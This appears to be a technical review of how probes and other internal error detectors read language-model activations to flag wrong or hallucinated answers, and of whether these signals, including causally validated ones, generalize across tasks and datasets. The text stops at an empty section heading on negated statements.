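# Generalization of correlational and causally validated error signals in language models

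## How internal error detectors are built and what an intervention can show

An internal error detector is a classifier that reads the numbers a large language model computes while writing an answer and scores how likely the answer is to be wrong. It needs no reference answer when it is used, so it can flag a doubtful answer before anyone relies on it. Developers do need questions with checkable answers to fit the detector, and they often use trivia. A law firm considering a detector that catches most of a model's wrong answers to trivia questions would need to know whether it also works on questions of law.

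A detector's good score on trivia shows only that some pattern inside the model correlates with trivia errors, and detectors built on such patterns often fail on a new task. For most known patterns, the evidence is only correlational. For a few, researchers have also intervened by changing the signal while the model was running and measuring whether its errors changed more than under a matched control. Researchers disagree about whether signals that pass this test, called causally validated signals, generalize better to new settings than merely correlational ones. It seems reasonable to expect them to. The disagreement is partly about what an intervention can show.

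### What a detector reads

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each layer and each token position the model holds a vector of numbers, often several thousand of them, and these numbers are its activations. The vector that runs through the whole stack is the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice: an attention module brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms what is already at that position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update, with normalisation steps left out, as

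$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has made its addition. The stream at any layer is therefore the sum of the input and everything earlier components wrote. A detector attached halfway up can pick up any of that material, including leftovers that no later layer uses. The same additive structure lets a researcher insert a vector of their own, which later layers then process along with the rest.

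A neuron is a single coordinate inside an MLP. Some detectors read only a few neurons. H-neurons, for example, make up under 0.1% of a model's neurons and reportedly predict hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported. Single neurons are awkward units to work with because many respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats and programming-language tokens. Switching off such a neuron to study one behaviour may disturb others.

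Researchers therefore also look for features, which are patterns spread over many coordinates that correspond to one concept. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that re-expresses an activation vector $a$ as a combination of many candidate features, only a few of them active at once:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(a - b_e) + c_e), \qquad \hat a = W_d z + b_d.$$

Here ReLU sets negative values to zero, each entry of $z$ is the strength of one feature, and each column of $W_d$ is that feature's direction in activation space. Training minimises $\|a-\hat a\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$, which penalises both poor reconstruction and the use of many features. Zhao stresses that the resulting features are a proposed decomposition, since another training run or dictionary size may divide the same activations differently. Detectors can use these features as input. For example, *HalluSAE*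 (2026) describes a classifier fitted on selected features to separate hallucinated from factual text.

### Fitting and scoring a probe

The commonest detector is a linear probe. To build one, a researcher asks the model a few thousand questions, marks each answer right ($y=0$) or wrong ($y=1$), and stores the activation vector $h$ from a chosen layer and token position. Logistic regression then finds a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ for the formula

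$$p(\text{wrong}\mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}$$

so that the predicted probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. The model's own weights stay fixed throughout. The vector $w$ is a direction in activation space: the further an activation lies along it, the higher the error score. A simpler recipe skips the regression and takes the mean activation for wrong answers minus the mean for right ones, $\Delta\mu = \mu_1 - \mu_0$.

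The standard measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly drawn right one. A value of 1.0 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything below 0.5 means that right answers tend to get higher error scores than wrong ones. AUROC depends only on ranking, so raising the score of every legal answer by the same amount would not change AUROC on legal questions. However, an alarm threshold chosen on trivia would then go off far too often on legal questions.

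A high AUROC also needs a baseline for comparison. One is a control task, in which the researcher refits the probe on randomly assigned labels. If the probe scores nearly as well on these, its success comes from its own capacity. Another is an output-confidence baseline, which uses only the probabilities the model assigns to its output tokens. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) uses the entropy of the first answer token, $-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$, which is large when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. If a probe does no better than this baseline, reading the activations has not improved error detection.

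Even a probe that meets both criteria may be detecting the wrong property. Barez and colleagues point out that a probe can succeed by detecting something that merely correlates with its target, and that later layers may never use the information it decodes. For example, if a model's trivia errors were mostly about obscure people, a probe that detected obscure names would seem to be an excellent error detector. But it would be of little use on contract law, where the names are ordinary and the mistakes are in the reasoning.

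### Why a signal may predict an error

A signal can predict errors because it helps cause them. For example, if a direction in the residual stream makes a model more likely to answer even when it has no relevant fact to retrieve, weakening that direction should reduce these errors.

Alternatively, the signal may be a by-product. An unfamiliar name might cause a failed retrieval and separately leave a trace of unfamiliarity in the activations. The trace predicts the error because the two share a cause, but erasing it does not change the failed retrieval. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) similarly describes its probe directions as correlates of the process by which a model commits to an answer.

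The signal may also be a consequence of the error, with the model detecting a mistake only after making it. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports a case that fits this reading, in which a probe fires when an earlier step in a chain of reasoning contains a corrupted value. Replacing that value cut the probe's firing rate from 96–100% to 32–39%, without a proportional gain in accuracy. Because the replacement changed the text and did not directly alter the activations, this result only hints at the signal's role. The position where a probe reads the signal narrows the possibilities a little. A signal read at the last token of the question cannot be a response to an error in the written answer, though the model may have nearly decided what to write by then.

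Intervening on an error signal can be expected to change a model's errors only if the signal helps cause them. A signal that is a by-product of whatever causes the errors, or that registers them after they occur, can still detect them well. It may also generalize between subjects such as trivia and law, if the same underlying cause or registering process operates in both. A signal that does cause errors may be specific to one subject.

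A single probe can also read both features that drive the model's answer and features that only correlate with it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes an experiment that broke activations into sparse-autoencoder features and ranked them twice, once by how much a probe relied on each and once by how sensitive the model's true-or-false output was to it. Ablating the features that ranked high on both lists flipped the output far more often than ablating equally large sets of random features or features that ranked high only on the probe's list, and the text stayed coherent.

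### Ablation, steering and patching

Ablation removes a neuron, feature or direction while the model runs. For a neuron or feature the researcher sets its activation to zero, $z_j \leftarrow 0$. For a direction $w$ the operation subtracts whatever part of the activation lies along it:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\,w.$$

After the component along $w$ is removed, $w^\top \tilde h = 0$ for every input, so a probe reading $w$ at that point would give every answer the same score. If the model's errors also change, the removed component influenced them. A graded version multiplies a neuron's activation by a factor, $a' = \beta a$. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) scales neurons linked with invented references down to see whether fabrication falls and up to see whether it rises, with randomly chosen neurons as a control. The output remained valid in format in at least 97% of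 cases under every condition, so general breakdown is an unlikely explanation for any change.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha v.$$

The vector $v$ may be a probe's $w$ or the mean difference $\Delta\mu$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention. If $v$ points from right answers towards wrong ones and the signal is causal, the model should make fewer errors when $\alpha$ is negative and more when it is positive.

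Activation patching copies a value from one run of the model into another. The researcher takes a clean input $x$ on which the model behaves as wanted and a similar corrupted input $\tilde x$ on which it does not, then reruns the corrupted input with the activations at chosen sites $S$ replaced by those from the clean run. With $m$ as a measure of behaviour, Zhao defines the normalised patch score as

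$$\rho_S = \frac{m(\text{patched}) - m(\text{corrupted})}{m(\text{clean}) - m(\text{corrupted})}.$$

Let $m$ be the model's raw score for the right answer minus its score for a wrong one. If $m$ is 4 on the clean run, −2 on the corrupted run and 2.5 after the patch, then $\rho_S = 4.5/6 = 0.75$, so the copied activations reversed three quarters of the drop in $m$. One advantage of patching is that the inserted values come from a real run of the model, although the surrounding activations come from a different run.

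### What the results license

According to Zhao, ablation suggests that a feature is necessary on a distribution of inputs, and steering suggests that it is sufficient in a context. If removing a feature corrects wrong trivia answers, the feature was necessary for those errors on those questions, but the legal errors that concern the law firm may have another cause. If adding a direction makes a model err, the direction is enough to produce errors in that context, but the model's ordinary errors may arise differently. A null result from ablation is also weaker evidence than it seems, because other components may compensate for the ablated one. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) showed this for attention layers, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) showed it for single attention heads, although the repair was imperfect.

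Almost any large enough disruption to a network makes it err more, so a rise in errors after steering is weak evidence without a control. A fall is harder to produce by accident, but it can happen because the model answers fewer questions. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, separates the share of questions a model answers, $C$, from the error rate among those it answers, $R_{\text{sel}}$. The errors per question asked are then $C \times R_{\text{sel}}$. If a model answers all of 100 questions and gets 30 wrong, and after steering answers only 50 and gets 15 wrong, its errors have halved but $R_{\text{sel}}$ is still 30%.

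An intervention can also produce activations unlike any the model normally produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use simple geometry to show how easily this happens. Suppose normal activations fill a disc of radius $r$. The points $(r,0)$ and $(0,r)$ are on its edge, but a patch that combines the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives $(r,r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre and therefore outside the disc. They found the same drift in practice with mean-difference patching, sparse-autoencoder reconstructions and a learned form of patching called distributed alignment search. The drift is harmless if later layers ignore it, but misleading if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs never do, because the model can then give the expected answer for reasons unrelated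 to how it normally works.

It is harder to say how often that happens. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four models, inactive on every test prompt, so that they could tell which successful interventions depended on one. Checking how far an altered activation lies from normal ones did not catch these misleading interventions. On a task about gendered pronouns, two common distance measures had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46, meaning that the misleading interventions tended to look more normal than the sound ones. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their usual range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure reached about 30% on one grammar task, but only for an optimised search that the researchers had deliberately barred from using the main natural signal. These results are fairly reassuring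 for ordinary steering and ablation, but less so for methods that search for whichever intervention works best. The check on unmodified models could also miss pathways whose neurons each stay within their normal range.

Matched controls can rule out simpler explanations for a steering effect. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares steering along learned mean-difference directions with steering along three substitutes: random directions of the same length, directions computed after shuffling the labels, and directions chosen to disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The learned directions moved the target behaviour by 0.124 on average, while the effects of all three substitutes were near zero. Matching for length rules out the size of the intervention as the explanation, and matching for disturbance rules out general damage to the model's output, which is the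 likelier confound when studying errors. Huang adds paraphrases and statements with reversed labels to detect directions that track a sentence's form rather than its truth. A signal that outperforms such controls can be called "causally validated", but only for the setting in which researchers tested it.

### Detection transfer and intervention transfer

An error signal can generalise in two senses. Detection transfer is how well a detector fitted in one setting separates right from wrong answers in another, without refitting. Researchers measure it by computing AUROC on the new questions with the old $w$. Intervention transfer is whether changing the signal alters the model's errors in the new setting as it did in the old. Researchers measure it by steering or ablating along the old direction and comparing the change in errors with a matched control.

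Detection and control can each generalize to a new domain without the other. If a direction tracks a by-product of errors that is common to trivia and law, it will detect errors well in both domains, but steering along it won't change them. A direction may also keep its effect on errors in legal text while something unrelated, such as question length, begins to move activations along it. Steering then still works, but the score is too noisy to rank answers. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark built on 500 concepts, therefore grades methods on detection and steering separately.

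There is direct evidence that the two tasks favour different directions. Sadeghi and Becker built a family of directions,

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

where $\Sigma_W$ describes how activations vary among examples with the same label. A small $\lambda$ discounts directions in which activations vary widely for irrelevant reasons, which helps detection; a large $\lambda$ gives back the plain mean difference. They compared steering at equal disturbance to neutral text. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the best steering direction lay closer to the mean difference than the best detecting one in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Their result concerns directions computed by this formula and not trained logistic probes, which can behave differently when examples are few. It still means that a failure to steer with a probe's own $w$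 is poor evidence that the concept has no causal role, because a neighbouring direction might have worked.

Three kinds of change matter for the trivia detector. First, the domain or the type of error may change. For example, the questions may be about statutes instead of capitals and dates, or the mistakes may come from faulty inference instead of false recall. Second, the prompt format may change while the content stays the same, for example from multiple choice to free text. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) measures both kinds of transfer for a single direction under this kind of change. Third, the model may change, through an update or through the further training that turns a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into a chat model that follows instructions.

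Unlike new questions, a new model version may change what information the same coordinates carry. If two versions share an architecture, a researcher can test the old direction directly. If their activation spaces differ in size, the direction must be translated, and the translation depends on whether it is used for steering or probing. Sadeghi and Becker fit one linear map from model A's activations to model B's and another from B's back to A's. A steering vector is a displacement, so it goes through the forward map, $M_{A\to B}\,v$. A probe turns an activation into a score, so it goes through the transpose of the reverse map, $M_{B\to A}^\top w$. Between models from three different families, the translated probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. The translated mean difference kept a smaller share of its steering effect in 11 of 12 model pairs,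 but nine of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive by criteria set in advance.

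## The view that error signals are specific to each task

If a language model uses different internal components to recall a capital city, solve an arithmetic problem and summarise a court judgment, its errors on each task have different causes, and the activations that accompany those errors should differ too. There would then be no reason to expect a detector fitted to trivia to work on law. Causal validation would not change this, since a signal may cause errors in only one subject.

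The evidence for this view comes from experiments that tested whether error detection transfers between tasks. The researchers did not alter the model's activations, so the results do not directly show whether interventions transfer.

### Early failures on grounded text

*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) studied grounded generation, in which a model must keep to information supplied in its prompt. Llama-2-13B wrote summaries of news articles, dialogue replies that used a supplied fact, and restaurant descriptions from a list of attributes. Annotators marked every span that the supplied text did not support, even if it was true, and the probes predicted from the hidden states whether a response contained such a span. The best probes had F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.75 on summaries, 0.94 on dialogue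 and 0.90 on restaurant descriptions. A professional annotator who judged the same responses scored 0.55, 0.89 and 0.79.

The researchers then moved probes between tasks, using equal amounts of training data throughout. The F1 scores were:

| Tested on | Trained on summaries | Trained on dialogue | Trained on descriptions | Tuned coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
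| Dialogue | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Descriptions | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

The coin flags responses at random, at whatever rate gives the best F1. This comparison is needed because indiscriminate flagging gives a high F1 when hallucinations are common. If a share $p$ of responses contain hallucinations, flagging every response scores $2p/(1+p)$, which is 0.70 for the restaurant descriptions, where $p$ is 54%. The dialogue probe's 0.71 on those descriptions is therefore no better than guessing. On summaries, however, the probes from other tasks scored nearly as high as the summary probe and far higher than the coin. That is substantial transfer, although CH-Wang and colleagues describe the overall result as a lack of generalization.

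The F1 of 0.06 is also hard to interpret. It means that the summary probe flagged hardly any of the faulty descriptions. The probe may have failed to score faulty descriptions above correct ones, or its threshold may have been too high for the new task. AUROC would distinguish these two possibilities, but the cross-task scores are all F1.

Scores could also drop sharply when the task stayed the same. A probe trained on hallucinations that the model had produced in news summaries scored 0.75 on other hallucinations of that kind, but 0.17 on errors that people had inserted into summaries. CH-Wang and colleagues left open whether each probe had overfitted to peculiarities of its dataset or there was no consistent hallucination signal to find.

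### Output confidence and apparent transfer

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, ran a much wider test, with four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and ten datasets that included trivia, arithmetic, film-review sentiment and common-sense reasoning. They also built a stronger probe. Earlier detectors usually read the last token of the answer or of the question, but theirs reads the exact answer tokens, meaning those that would change whether the answer is correct if they were altered. If a model names Hartford as the capital of Connecticut and then describes the city, the exact answer is "Hartford".

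For Mistral-7B-Instruct, moving the probe from the last generated token to the last exact answer token raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, and from 0.74 to 0.92 on arithmetic. On Winobias, which tests whether gender stereotypes distort a model's reading of pronouns, AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.92. Weak probes are therefore not a good explanation for the transfer failures that followed.

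For each test dataset, the researchers chose the layer and token position that worked best there, fitted probes at that position on each of the other datasets, and scored them by

$$\max(\mathrm{AUROC},\; 1-\mathrm{AUROC}).$$

This measure gives a reversed probe with an AUROC of 0.3 a score of 0.7. That is reasonable for testing whether a direction carries any information about errors, but a law firm with no labelled legal answers would not know that it had to reverse its detector's scores. The measure also cannot fall below 0.5, so chance variation alone raises scores above that level. Both this measure and the choice of position on the test dataset make transfer look better than it would be in use.

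Most scores in the resulting matrix for Mistral-7B-Instruct were above 0.5, but little of this apparent generalization remained after Orgad and colleagues subtracted the score of an output-confidence baseline, the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens. (A logit is the raw score from which the model computes a token's probability.) The remaining transfer was mostly between datasets that require similar skills, such as recalling facts or applying common sense. Transfer from TriviaQA to arithmetic, but not in the other direction, also remained and had no obvious explanation. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models have several skill-specific encodings of truthfulness, and advised caution in deploying trained detectors.

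This control settles the practical choice between the two methods, but it says less about what the probe detects, since two detectors with the same AUROC may catch different errors. Combining their scores would show whether the probe adds anything. The control does show that a probe's advantage over the logits is mostly limited to the task it was trained on. On Winobias, the probe's AUROC is 0.92 and the logits' is 0.53, but the extra information behind that gap generally failed to carry over to other tasks.

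Even a single dataset can contain several kinds of error. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and trained further probes to recognise the pattern of responses. Across the four models, the probes identified questions that drew many different answers with an AUROC of 0.84–0.90, but questions on which the model kept giving the same wrong answer with an AUROC of only 0.59–0.67. A detector trained mainly on errors that vary between samples might therefore do poorly on legal questions if the model keeps making the same legal mistakes.

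### Separate directions for separate tasks

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) looked for a geometric reason why transfer fails. They describe earlier results as mixed. In one experiment, probes trained on simple factual statements about several subjects worked on a new subject, but in a later replication their accuracy fell by about 20% when the statements contained negations.

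They fitted a separate logistic probe for each of seven datasets. Three consist largely of factual recall (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), two of arithmetic (SVAMP and GSM8K), one of biology questions (BioASQ) and one of questions about a passage (SQuAD). In the main experiments, the probes used activations from the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at the token that ends the answer. Results were similar at another layer, at another token position and in two other models. Probes transferred well among the three factual-recall datasets, while biology and arithmetic remained isolated.

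The researchers then compared the probes' weight vectors. For probes $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, the cosine similarity

$$\cos(\theta_A,\theta_B)=\frac{\theta_A^\top\theta_B}{\|\theta_A\|\,\|\theta_B\|}$$

is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are orthogonal. Most pairs scored below 0.5, while TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which transferred well, scored above 0.7. Across all pairs, the more similar two probes were, the less AUROC was lost in transfer ($r=0.59$).

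Azizian and colleagues made a second comparison using sparse probes. An ordinary probe spreads its weight over all 3,584 coordinates of the activation vector. They replaced its penalty on squared weights with a penalty on absolute weights, $\lambda_1\|\theta\|_1$, which set many weights to exactly zero without reducing AUROC. The coordinates with non-zero weights are the probe's support. Supports overlapped by more than 30% for the pairs that transferred well but by less than 15% for most others. A two-dimensional map of the activations also showed separate clusters for most tasks, and the split between right and wrong answers was much less visible than the split between tasks.

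They tested in several experiments whether training on more tasks would solve the problem, and it did not. Probes trained on six datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. Fitting a weighted sum of the other six probes to labels from the seventh dataset did not close the gap. A larger network with 16 small expert probes and a gate that chose between them did not close it either. It only matched a linear probe trained on the same six datasets, even when the researchers tuned its settings on the test task.

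They also tried to make transferred probes safer with conformal prediction, which uses labelled calibration data to set a threshold that caps an error rate. They aimed to accept no more than 30% of wrong answers as correct. The standard method accepted 25% on average, but the 80th percentile across tests was 47%. A stricter variant designed for multiple tasks lowered the average to 9% but accepted only 24% of the right answers.

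These experiments are the best evidence that a detector trained on a few tasks will disappoint on a new one. The geometric explanation is less secure:

- "Orthogonal" overstates the result. Two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.4, for example, would indicate considerable overlap.
- Sparse probes can differ for an uninteresting reason. When several coordinates carry much the same information, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the rest, and small changes in the data can alter which one survives. The overlap between two probes fitted on separate halves of the same dataset would show how much of the difference is due to this.
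- Separate clusters do not imply separate error directions. If the same direction divides right from wrong answers within each cluster, a probe's AUROC will carry over and only its threshold will need to change.
- Cosine similarity explains about 35% of the variation in transfer loss ($r^2$). The 42 ordered pairs also come from only seven datasets, so they are not independent.

One probe trained on all seven datasets did only slightly worse than the seven specialised probes, and adding up the specialised probes' weights worked about as well. A single direction can therefore detect errors on many tasks even if there is no single underlying signal, because it can be a sum of nearly unrelated parts. Such a direction may not work on a new task.

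### Datasets that give the label away

A probe may also fail to transfer because its training data contained an easier cue than the error itself. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) argue in *PARALLAX* that such cues explain much of the reported progress in detecting hallucinations. They compared 22 detection methods on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B, and ran a few of the methods on two of the datasets with eleven more models. They report that in four of the six datasets, the prompt includes both a correct and a hallucinated answer, so a detector can succeed by picking up differences in wording.

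To measure this, they built a baseline that compares the wording of the hallucinated answer with that of the reference answer, without using a language model. Its AUROC was 0.98 on HaluEval, a widely used benchmark of hallucinated and correct text, 0.89 on a legal dataset and about 0.7 on the other two. They then tested their own detector, DRIFT, which uses changes in hidden states between upper layers. Its AUROC on HaluEval fell from 0.96 to 0.62 when the model wrote its own responses.

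The 0.98 is weaker evidence than it looks because the baseline has access to the reference answer, which a deployed detector would not have. The fall to 0.62 is stronger evidence, although letting the model write its own responses also changes the errors the detector has to find.

Other work supports the general complaint without relying on a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that hallucinated responses tend to be longer in HaluEval and other datasets, and that simple length statistics often match or beat sophisticated detectors. In *FlashAttention with Statistics*, Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026) trained a word-frequency classifier on the answers alone in HaluBench, a mixed question-answering benchmark. The classifier scored 0.84, so they filtered the dataset before using it. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat HaluBench as largely free of such artifacts,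 and their main positive result is DRIFT's score of 0.91 on it. Some of that score may also come from wording.

A change in the data can even reverse a signal. Singh, Paudel and Roy (2026), in *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers*, trained detectors on 18 kinds of signal, most of them taken from inside a model that reads the text. On a new collection of datasets, six to nine of these signals changed direction, depending on the reading model. They attribute the detectors' weaker performance there mainly to document length, because they had cut source documents to 1,200 characters in training and the new ones averaged about 3,000. If they are right, much of the failure was not caused by a new kind of error.

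*PARALLAX* also includes a transfer table, but it is a poor test of task-specificity because most of its DRIFT probes performed badly even on the datasets they were trained on. The probe for RAGTruth, a benchmark of answers based on retrieved documents, scored 0.44 on its own data, so its 0.31 on HaluBench does not show that a working signal failed to transfer. Only the HaluBench probe did well on its own data, scoring 0.80 there and between 0.48 and 0.60 on the other datasets. The best transfer was from HaluEval to HaluBench, at 0.73. Hussain and Kantarcioglu attribute this to a shared format, but their own classification gives the two datasets different formats.

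### The conflict over RAGTruth

*PARALLAX* claims that all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but its own results table also contains scores of 0.39 and 0.78. RAGTruth has close to 18,000 responses from six models, in which human annotators marked the content that the retrieved documents did not support. If internal detectors did fail on it, their successes on other datasets would appear to result from flaws in those datasets.

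In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) found almost the opposite. They gave the source documents, question and response to a language model that had not written the response (the observer) and averaged its middle-layer activations over the response. A linear probe trained on these averages from 15,090 RAGTruth responses had an AUROC of 0.879–0.894 on 2,700 others, depending on the observer. Pooling responses from the six generators inflates this result because some generators hallucinate much more often than others. Within single generators, the best observer averaged 0.857, still far above chance.

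Some differences between the two studies can be ruled out as the main cause of their different results. One is whether the probe reads the activations of the model that wrote the text, since probes have worked both ways. Singh and colleagues also used models that had not written the text, and reached 0.81–0.84 on RAGTruth after training on 10,563 responses. With the writing model's own activations, Rathmayr and colleagues cite a published 0.803 on RAGTruth for SAPLMA, a simple probe on a single layer, whereas Hussain and Kantarcioglu's version of SAPLMA scored 0.46. Layer choice is also unlikely to be responsible. *PARALLAX* reads layers from 60% of the way up the model, only a little above the best layers in *Grounding Probes*, where using even the final layer lowered the score by no more than 0.08.

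Sample size matters more, because a probe with many features and few examples can fit its training labels through coincidental patterns. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 RAGTruth responses, about 400 of them for training, while DRIFT computes 49,164 features for each response. Rathmayr and colleagues had this problem even with 15,090 responses and at most 5,120 features. Before they limited its capacity, the probe on their largest observer had an AUROC of 0.9995 on the training data and 0.801 on the test data. Compressing the activations to 512 components raised the test AUROC to 0.894, and a stronger penalty on the weights worked about equally well.

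Overfitting may not fully explain the *PARALLAX* scores, since an overfitted probe would normally retain some of the signal. Sampling error cannot explain the rest. With about 100 test responses, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of roughly 0.06, so the scores are compatible with a weak signal but not with one near 0.88.

The labels are another possible cause. Both studies rely on RAGTruth's human annotations, but an annotation is valid only for the response that the annotator read, and Llama-3.3-70B wrote none of RAGTruth's responses. *PARALLAX* describes RAGTruth in one place as a dataset for which the model generates its own responses, and in another as a set of responses that experts had annotated. If Hussain and Kantarcioglu generated new responses and scored them against the old labels, most methods should perform near chance. If they used the original responses, sample size and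 overfitting are the most likely causes. Running their pipeline on the full dataset with the original text would show which explanation is correct. Until then, the results of Rathmayr and colleagues and of Singh and colleagues are good evidence that activations carry a usable error signal on RAGTruth.

Without further training, the RAGTruth probes transferred unevenly to HaluEval, scoring 0.837–0.943 on question answering, 0.682–0.804 on dialogue and 0.643–0.704 on summaries. RAGTruth contains no dialogue, which may explain the lower dialogue scores. But it does contain summaries, on which the same probes had scored 0.770–0.838. Sharing a task was therefore not enough for good transfer, which is a problem for any simple version of the task-specific view. Transfer was also uneven within medicine, where a detector in *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) scored 0.954 on one set of research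 questions and 0.474 on questions from a licensing exam.

Response length may have improved the question-answering result. In RAGTruth, length alone predicts hallucination with an AUROC of 0.712 for question answering but only 0.515 for summaries, and HaluEval's hallucinated responses also tend to be longer. A probe that partly detects length would have an advantage on question answering in both datasets. Length had a small effect on RAGTruth itself, where comparing only responses of similar length lowered the best probe's AUROC from 0.894 to 0.881. The same comparison on HaluEval would show how much of the transfer depends on length.

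Another result from *Grounding Probes* fits the task-specific view better. Rathmayr and colleagues also trained probes on up to 428,619 answers that models had given without any source text. These probes scored only 0.642–0.723 on RAGTruth, despite having far more training data. The two sets of probes also differed in other ways, including layer and numerical precision, and the smallest gap shrank to 0.08 after the researchers removed the largest of those differences. It is still reasonable to think that failing to recall a fact and departing from a document produce partly different signals.

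### What failed transfer leaves open

A failed transfer shows that one fitted probe did not carry over. The two tasks may still have an error signal in common, as a simple calculation illustrates. Suppose that wrong trivia answers differ from right ones by 1 unit along a direction that all tasks share, and by 2 units along a direction that matters only for trivia. Suppose also that activations vary independently along each direction with a standard deviation of 1. The best trivia probe then gives the two directions weights of 1 and 2. If its scores follow a bell curve for both right and wrong answers, its AUROC is

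$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt 2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $d$ is the gap between the two average scores, divided by their standard deviation. On trivia $d=\sqrt5$, which gives 0.94.

On legal questions, right and wrong answers no longer differ along the trivia-only direction, but the activations still vary along it, which adds noise to the probe's score. The probe's AUROC falls to 0.62, whereas a probe that used only the shared direction would score 0.76 on both tasks. If wrong legal answers lay 1 unit the opposite way along the trivia direction, the trivia probe would score 0.38 and would order right and wrong legal answers incorrectly more often than not.

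The same example reproduces much of what Azizian and colleagues observed. If law has its own 2-unit direction, the best legal and trivia probes have a cosine similarity of only 0.2. The best combination of six such probes scores 0.71 on a seventh task, where a specialised probe would score 0.94. Low similarity, poor transfer and the failure of combined probes are therefore all compatible with a shared signal, if it is weaker than the task-specific ones.

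Training on one dataset at a time is a poor way to test whether real models contain such a signal. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports several failed transfers but also argues that low transfer does not rule out a general direction. In that paper, a probe trained jointly on all the domains did well on each of them.

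## The view that a general signal exists and narrow training misses it

If strong task-specific cues can mask a weaker general error signal, as in the example of trivia and law, many failed transfers may result only from the choice of training data. Researchers could then find the general signal by training on many kinds of error at once.

A language model could plausibly learn such a signal from ordinary text, where true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. A model that tracks which kind of text it is reading can therefore predict the next words better. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer toy transformer on data with this property, and it developed a linear separation between true and false statements. This shows one way a general signal could arise,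 though larger models may work differently.

### Training on many datasets

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, first reproduced the problem. They trained a logistic probe on Llama-2-7B-chat using only TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. The probe classified 82% of TruthfulQA answers correctly but averaged 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63%.

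They then trained probes on 41 datasets covering 14 tasks, and tested them on the same eight datasets, which belong to three other tasks: answering questions from memory, summarising and completing sentences. The logistic probe now averaged 69% and a mean-difference probe 70%. Asking the model gave 65%, and a threshold on the probability of the answer gave 61%. The probes' advantage varied between models. On Mistral-7B the mean-difference probe reached 77% and the better baseline 64%, but on Llama-2-13B-chat the figures were 74% and 73%.

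Accuracy generally rose as Liu and colleagues added tasks, whereas 10 examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. The earlier example, in which wrong answers differ from right ones by 1 unit along a shared direction and by 2 units along a task-specific one, can explain this. A mean-difference probe trained equally on $K$ tasks gives the shared direction a weight of 1 and each specific direction a weight of only $2/K$. On a new task, its AUROC is

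$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{1+4/K}}\right),$$

which rises from 0.62 for one task to 0.75 for forty, just short of what the shared direction achieves on its own. More examples from the same task would not help, because they would leave the weights unchanged.

Specific signals still helped in Liu and colleagues' experiments. The logistic probe's average accuracy rose from 69% to 79% when they included training data from the test datasets.

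Some of the transfer could have come from writing style, since GPT-4-turbo wrote the false answers for many of the datasets. Style is less likely to explain the results on the three sentence-completion datasets, which come with their own wrong endings. On those datasets, the mean-difference probe averaged 68%, about 8 points above either baseline. However, few of the wrong answers in the collection were the probed model's own mistakes, and Liu and colleagues left intervention tests for later work.

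### Why probes fail on negated statements

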